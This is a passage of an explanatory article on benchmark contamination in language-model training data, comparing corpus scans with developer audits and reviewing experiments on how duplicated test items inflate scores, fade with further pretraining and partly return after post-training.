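- **MuSR** fits the argument best. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, while accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles hardly moved. But the model was close to guessing on those puzzles throughout, so they could hardly have revealed a wider gain.
- **MBPP** rose by 7.2 percentage points on the other half, and the related benchmark, HumanEval, rose by 11.7. That looks more like learning to program.
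- **ZebraLogic** didn't improve on the other half, and one heavily altered set of duplicates lowered the score by 8.5 points.

Training on similar but non-duplicate text didn't produce comparable gains on any of the three, so topic similarity alone doesn't explain the effect.

A further experiment used fewer duplicates. Duplicates of a given MBPP problem made up 40% of the closest 0.1% of text, so the researchers estimated 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They put four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items into a set of 10,000 examples and trained three models on it for ten passes. On the other half of MuSR, these models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher than models trained without the duplicates. For the Olmo model, part of the gap arose because the comparison model got worse during training.

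The authors call this rate of duplication realistic, but it comes from MBPP, and Olmo's data had no natural duplicates of MuSR. The duplicates also made up 5% of the training examples. The experiment shows that a few duplicates per item can raise a score, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice.

### Why developers report much lower rates

Developers who check training corpora report much smaller numbers. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, calls contamination "rare in all of our data", with matches in no more than 0.026% of any dataset's documents. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) flagged 243 of about 62 million documents in a corpus built from Common Crawl. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) searched samples of four corpora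 for 12 benchmarks and found matches for fewer than 0.3% of the items in nine of the benchmarks.

These figures seem to contradict the scan, but they measure different things. The results for MMLU alone show how much depends on the method:

| Audit | Text searched | What counts as a match | Result for MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | All of DCLM-baseline, 2.95 billion documents | 80% of a question's 50-character pieces | 28.4% of questions |
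| Kim and colleagues | Up to 1 million documents from DCLM | One shared run of 13 words | 0.64% of questions |
| Gowtham and colleagues | About 62 million documents | An overlap score above a threshold | 117 documents, with 322 matching questions |
| *K2-Horizon* | Training data for six models | An overlap score of at least 0.85 | 66,296 documents |
| Balepur and colleagues | The live web, through Google | GPT-5's judgement of the search results | 45% of questions |

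The scan measures the share of a test that appears in the corpus, while K2-Horizon and FLUX report the share of the corpus's documents that contain test items. The second number is nearly always tiny because a corpus is so much larger than a test. In FLUX, the 117 documents with MMLU questions are about 0.0002% of the corpus. If the 322 matching questions in those documents are all different, they make up about 2.3% of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions. In K2-Horizon's data, 966 documents produced 5,218 matches with GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, an average of about four per problem. Those matches could cover the whole test or repeat a small part of it many times, and the share of documents would be tiny either way.

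Some filters are also much less likely to flag a document that contains only one test question. The *Infini-gram* developers once dropped a document from a corpus only if at least 80% of its 13-word runs occurred in their evaluation text. A long web page that quotes one question would pass. This filter removed 0.08% of the documents overall and none of the 476 million from Common Crawl.

Kim and colleagues count test items, as the scan does, but they searched at most a million documents per corpus, or about one in 2,950 of the documents in DCLM-baseline. If every dirty MMLU question had a single copy in the full corpus, a sample of this size would contain about 0.01% of the test (28.4% divided by 2,950). They found 0.64%, presumably because many questions have several copies and because one shared run of 13 words is a looser criterion. FLUX's corpus is also small, with roughly 60 billion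 tokens. At four bytes each, they come to about 0.24TB, about a fortieth of a monthly crawl.

Kim and colleagues' three exceptions were MMLU, SciQ (science questions) and BoolQ. Their highest contamination rates were 1.4% for MMLU, 4.9% for SciQ and 11.3% for BoolQ, all in FineWeb-Edu, an educational corpus. BoolQ's rate, like SQuAD's in the scan, probably reflects its use of Wikipedia passages.

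**Matching rules.** K2-Horizon and FLUX both used decon, a program from the Allen Institute for AI. K2-Horizon's version looks for shared runs of eight tokens, extends each match as far as possible, and gives rare wording more weight. It scores documents with both the question and the answer higher than those with only the question, whereas the Infini-gram mini scan mostly looks for the question alone. K2-Horizon's developers acknowledge that their method would miss paraphrased and translated items.

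They searched for 208 benchmarks but deleted matching documents only for the 18 whose results they report. This protects their own scores, but anyone who trains on the released data and tests on a benchmark outside those 18 would still need to check the data for it.

### SWE-bench and the limits of searching a crawl

SWE-bench is a harder case because the scan's results seem to conflict with evidence about training data. Xu and colleagues checked 500 items and found at most one dirty item in any corpus. The item count suggests that they used SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed subset of 500 problems. Yet OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of SWE-bench Verified's problems in training, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). OpenAI no longer trusted the benchmark, both for this reason and because many of the test programs it audited rejected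 correct solutions.

Both findings can be true, because models learn to program from much more than web pages. *K2-Horizon* describes one other source. Its developers used public records of GitHub activity to collect pull requests, which are proposed code changes with their descriptions and discussion. They kept the ones that the projects had accepted, then fetched each change and the code as it was beforehand. SWE-bench's makers used the same kind of material. This shows how a problem and its solution can get into training data without passing through Common Crawl, though it isn't evidence that K2-Horizon's models saw the test. HumanEval also points to sources outside Common Crawl. It is nearly absent from the crawls too, but K2-Horizon's developers removed 341 documents that matched an extended version of it.

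The scan also looks for the description of a problem, but a model can learn the solution without that description. Once a project accepts a fix, later copies of its code normally include the fix. A model trained on a later copy may have learned from the corrected code, even if the problem report was never in its training data.

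## Whether contaminated training data raises scores

Xu and colleagues searched text without training or testing any model, so their warning about inflated scores needs evidence from other experiments. Developers have often estimated the effect by comparing a finished model's scores on test questions with and without matches in its training data. These estimates vary widely. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues note in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) that Meta put the possible gain for Llama 3 at up to 14 percentage points on HellaSwag, while OpenAI saw very little effect on GPT-4's results. The comparison is also unreliable because questions with matches may be easier for other reasons. For example, a question that appears on many websites may concern a well-known fact.

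A controlled experiment avoids this problem. Researchers train two models in the same way, except that they add a known number of copies of the test items to one model's training data. Any difference in scores beyond chance comes from the copies. Training only one model takes less computation. Researchers add some of a benchmark's questions to its training data, leave out the rest, and compare the model's scores on the two groups.

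The cheaper design can miss part of the effect. *CleanScore* (2026) reports an experiment with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples. The examples included exact copies of half of a set of 120 arithmetic problems. Training on them also helped the models with the other half, because the models had learned the set's writing style.

### Thousands of copies of a mathematics test

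Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, used the full design with MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They pretrained dozens of models, giving each one its first long round of training from scratch. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training text was filtered web pages mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set.

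Adding up to 10 copies of the test set to the training data hardly changed the share of problems a model solved. The share rose sharply at around 100 copies and reached its ceiling at the highest numbers of copies. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. But these are very large amounts of test data. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies come to 140 million tokens, or 2% of the 6.9 billion the largest model trained on. The 3,162 copies come to 4.4 billion tokens.

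To test whether the models had learned any mathematics, the researchers gave them reworded problems with the original numbers, and problems with the original wording but new numbers. The gain vanished in both cases. Even with 3,162 copies, the largest model solved 2 of the 5,000 reworded problems (0.04%) and none of those with new numbers. It had memorised the solutions as continuations of particular strings of text, so it no longer produced them when the text changed.

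This result may not hold for larger models. The models trained without any copies also solved almost none of the altered problems, so they had no mathematical skill for extra examples to improve. Bordt and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained over 20 points on a benchmark after training on reworded versions of its questions. A model of that size can evidently learn an answer from one wording of a question and use it when the wording changes.

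Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, which is lower when a model finds the benchmark's own solutions more probable. For each number of copies R, they fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with different amounts of computation C:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

E(R) is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited computation. It was 3.594 with no copies in the training data and 0.0347 with 316. With a single copy, almost all the models had a loss below 3.594. The researchers infer that one copy can lower the loss more than unlimited computation on clean text would, but this extrapolates far beyond the five small models they trained. A single copy hardly changed the number of problems solved, so copies can be detectable in the loss long before they raise the score.

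The scores also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable token. At temperature 1, it picks at random according to the probabilities, so it can depart from a memorised solution at any point. If it gives the right token a probability of 99% at each of 200 steps, it completes the solution only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). With 1,000 copies, moving from temperature 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40, to the level of a clean model. The authors suggest that a high temperature can separate memory from skill, but none of their models had much skill to compare with memory.

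### Multiple-choice tests need fewer copies

On a multiple-choice test, a model only has to assign the right option a higher probability than the others, so weak memorization can be enough. Bordt and colleagues mixed seven such benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and BoolQ, and added groups of questions with their correct answers to the training data 4, 12, 32 or 144 times. They left out 10,000 other questions for comparison.

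The models in the table below had about 20 training tokens per parameter. This ratio is known as Chinchilla, after the model whose developers recommended it for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computation. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Parameters | Held-back questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
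| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised the largest model's score by more than 15 points. The researchers didn't test single copies in these runs, because the expected effect of one or two points was within their margin of error. They estimate that one copy could add as much as 3 points to the 774-million-parameter model's score.

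This experiment used the cheaper design, but spillover doesn't seem to have distorted it. The team first removed near-duplicate questions, which were common in all seven benchmarks. On questions that neither model had seen, a heavily contaminated model then scored 42.2% and a clean one scored 41.9%.

### Forgetting during pretraining

The effect of contamination shrinks as a model trains on more text. With 12 copies of each question in the training data, the 124-million-parameter model gained 18 points when trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, but the gain was too small to detect at 15 times the optimal amount.

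To see why, Bordt and colleagues planted the questions only between the first and second Chinchilla amounts of data, then continued training on clean text. After one more Chinchilla amount (2.5 billion tokens for this model), the model still had an advantage on every group of planted questions. After five, it had no advantage on any group, including the one with 144 copies.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats this experiment with OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The advantage faded again, but for questions with 144 copies it was still statistically significant after five Chinchilla amounts of clean text. The researchers suspect that this group of questions was simply easier. If so, their result agrees with the earlier one.

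The forgetting requires new training text. When Bordt and colleagues instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, the advantage levelled off above zero. Models retained questions best when the copies were spread evenly over the whole training run, even better than when most copies came near the end.

A larger test started from a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. Adding four copies of each question from four benchmarks to its training data raised its scores by 17 points on average. Running 13% of the remaining training then removed 87% of the gain. Scores on two benchmarks returned to normal, while the other two stayed about 2 points too high.

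One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. What a model learned at step t₁ therefore counts for less at a later step t₂. The fraction left is

w = (1 − γλ) multiplied over all the steps from t₁ + 1 to t₂

where λ is the strength of the decay and γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step and usually changes during training. With λ = 0.1 and a constant γ of 0.0003, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot test questions faster than this formula predicts. The researchers therefore use it as a cautious estimate for models that they couldn't afford to train. By this estimate, OLMo-7B has forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3's largest version, with 405 billion parameters, has forgotten the first 10%.

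That leaves 90% of the largest Llama's data. This model is also much closer to the Chinchilla ratio than the smaller Llamas are. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount. For the 405-billion-parameter version, the same data would be less than twice the Chinchilla amount, and gains in the small models were still large at that ratio.

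Forgetting is also less reassuring because the number of copies stayed fixed in these experiments while the clean text grew. A developer who collects more of the web will usually collect more copies of popular test questions too, so the share of contaminated text may not fall.

### The effect can return after post-training

Most people use a model only after developers have put it through post-training. This typically includes fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, where the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested whether a benchmark that a model has forgotten stays forgotten through these stages.

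The experiment used four pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Google's Gemma 3. Each model was trained on another 25 billion tokens twice, once with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets in the first 2 billion tokens and once without them. The contaminated models' scores jumped and then fell back, and by the end of training they did not differ consistently from the uncontaminated models' scores.

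The researchers then gave both versions the same post-training on the benchmarks' practice questions, without any test items, and the gap reopened. The extra pretraining had therefore made the memory of the test items hard to detect but had not erased it. After fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the contaminated version scored more than 2 points higher in all but one of the comparisons they report, and the largest gap was about 4 points.

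So a contaminated model and a clean one can score the same after pretraining even though the contaminated one still holds usable information about the test. Bordt and colleagues studied only pretraining, so their results can't rule out an effect in finished models. But the gap that returned after post-training was small compared with the 15 to 17 points that four copies could add before forgetting. Kocyigit and Yildirim also post-trained on practice questions from the same benchmarks, which probably made the memory easier to recover than it would be with more general post-training.

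The individual gaps are uncertain too. For mid-range scores on GSM8K, the researchers' formula gives a margin of error of nearly 4 points for the difference between two models. This probably overstates the error, because the formula treats the scores as independent even though both models answered the same questions. But the formula leaves out chance differences between training runs. The main evidence is that the gaps point the same way across models and benchmarks.

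The two kinds of post-training had different effects on two related tests, GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K problems, and HumanEval, which tests programming. Fine-tuning widened the gap only on the contaminated benchmarks, which is consistent with it bringing back memorised answers. Reinforcement learning also produced a gap on the related tests, though a smaller one, so the contaminated models seem to have gained some real skill from the test items. Some of the gap on GSMPlus could still come from memory, since its problems are so close to the originals.

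When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their MATH models on the benchmark's practice problems, the models trained on more than 10 copies of the test set got worse at predicting the test solutions. This seems to contradict Kocyigit and Yildirim's result, but the two studies made different comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model before and after fine-tuning, while Kocyigit and Yildirim compared a contaminated model with a clean one after both were fine-tuned. A contaminated model can lose some of what it memorized during fine-tuning and still do better than a clean one.

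### Test items in the fine-tuning data

Contamination during fine-tuning has a stronger effect because the dataset is small and little training follows. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six complete benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model. The benchmarks were AIME 2024, AIME 2025, part of GPQA and three other mathematics tests.

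The model trained on contaminated data averaged 53.3% on these benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a version fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary examples. On AIME 2025, the score rose from 21.7% to 40.0%. A third version, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, averaged 61.2%, so a large amount of ordinary data raised the average more than contamination did.

Test items made up 27% of the contaminated fine-tuning data, a far larger share than in any web crawl. The 11-point gain is therefore weak evidence of how much a stray copy on a web page would raise scores. It is more relevant to datasets assembled for post-training, which infini-gram mini's indexes don't cover.

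### Two checks on ordinary web text

Those experiments all added test items to the training data. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced DCLM-baseline, instead removed items that were already there. The DCLM team looked for pages with an MMLU question and at least one of its answer options, and deleted the matching text. They searched only for the last sentence of each question, which caught more copies but also produced many false matches. They also removed HellaSwag items, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the cleaned data.

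Scores rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU and from 77.9% to 78.4% on HellaSwag. The team concluded that test items in the corpus were unlikely to explain its good results on these two benchmarks.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of the scan's findings, since Xu and colleagues later found 28.4% of MMLU's questions in the same corpus. The test was weak, though, because the model trained on only about 280 billion tokens, no more than 7% of the corpus. If each dirty question appeared once in the full corpus, about 2% of MMLU's questions would have been in the model's training data. Recalling all of them perfectly would have raised its score by only about one point, and two models can differ by that much by chance on a test of some 14,000 questions. More copies per question would make the expected effect larger. The HellaSwag result is even less informative, because the scan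 found almost none of that benchmark in any corpus.

*What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) compares 4-billion-parameter models trained on web text from different years. If a benchmark's release had spread its answers over the web, models trained on later text should have assigned those answers higher probabilities. The researchers detected no such increase for ARC, MMLU or PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. They also searched a sample of 55 billion tokens and found that only 2% to 3% of the test items shared a 13-word run with it, mostly because the sample included the items' source pages, such as WikiHow articles. They acknowledge that a sample this small can't rule out leaks.

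### What a dirty rate leaves out

A benchmark's dirty rate sets a rough limit on how much contamination can raise a score. If 28.4% of the questions are dirty and a model would get half of them right without contamination, memorising them all would add about 14 points to its score. For a model that would get 90% of them right anyway, it could add at most about 3 points. The larger gains in the training experiments came from weak models, which had plenty of room to improve. The limit applies only if memorising some questions doesn't help with the others, and it doesn't account for reworded copies.

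How much of that possible gain a model gets depends on facts the scan didn't record, most importantly the number of copies. In the experiments, a handful of copies had a very different effect from a hundred. Bordt and colleagues checked part of FineWeb-Edu and found that questions with a high overlap usually had fewer than ten close matches in 100 billion tokens. Infini-gram mini can count occurrences as easily as detect them, so a future scan could report the counts.

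The effect on scores also depends on whether the training data includes the answer along with the question, and some of the scan's matches lacked the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models improved significantly after training on questions with their answers.

A crawl also can't show when a model will be trained on a page. Developers may spread its text throughout pretraining, the pattern that led to the best recall, or use it early and follow it with trillions of other tokens. They may also filter the page out, so that it has no effect on the score.
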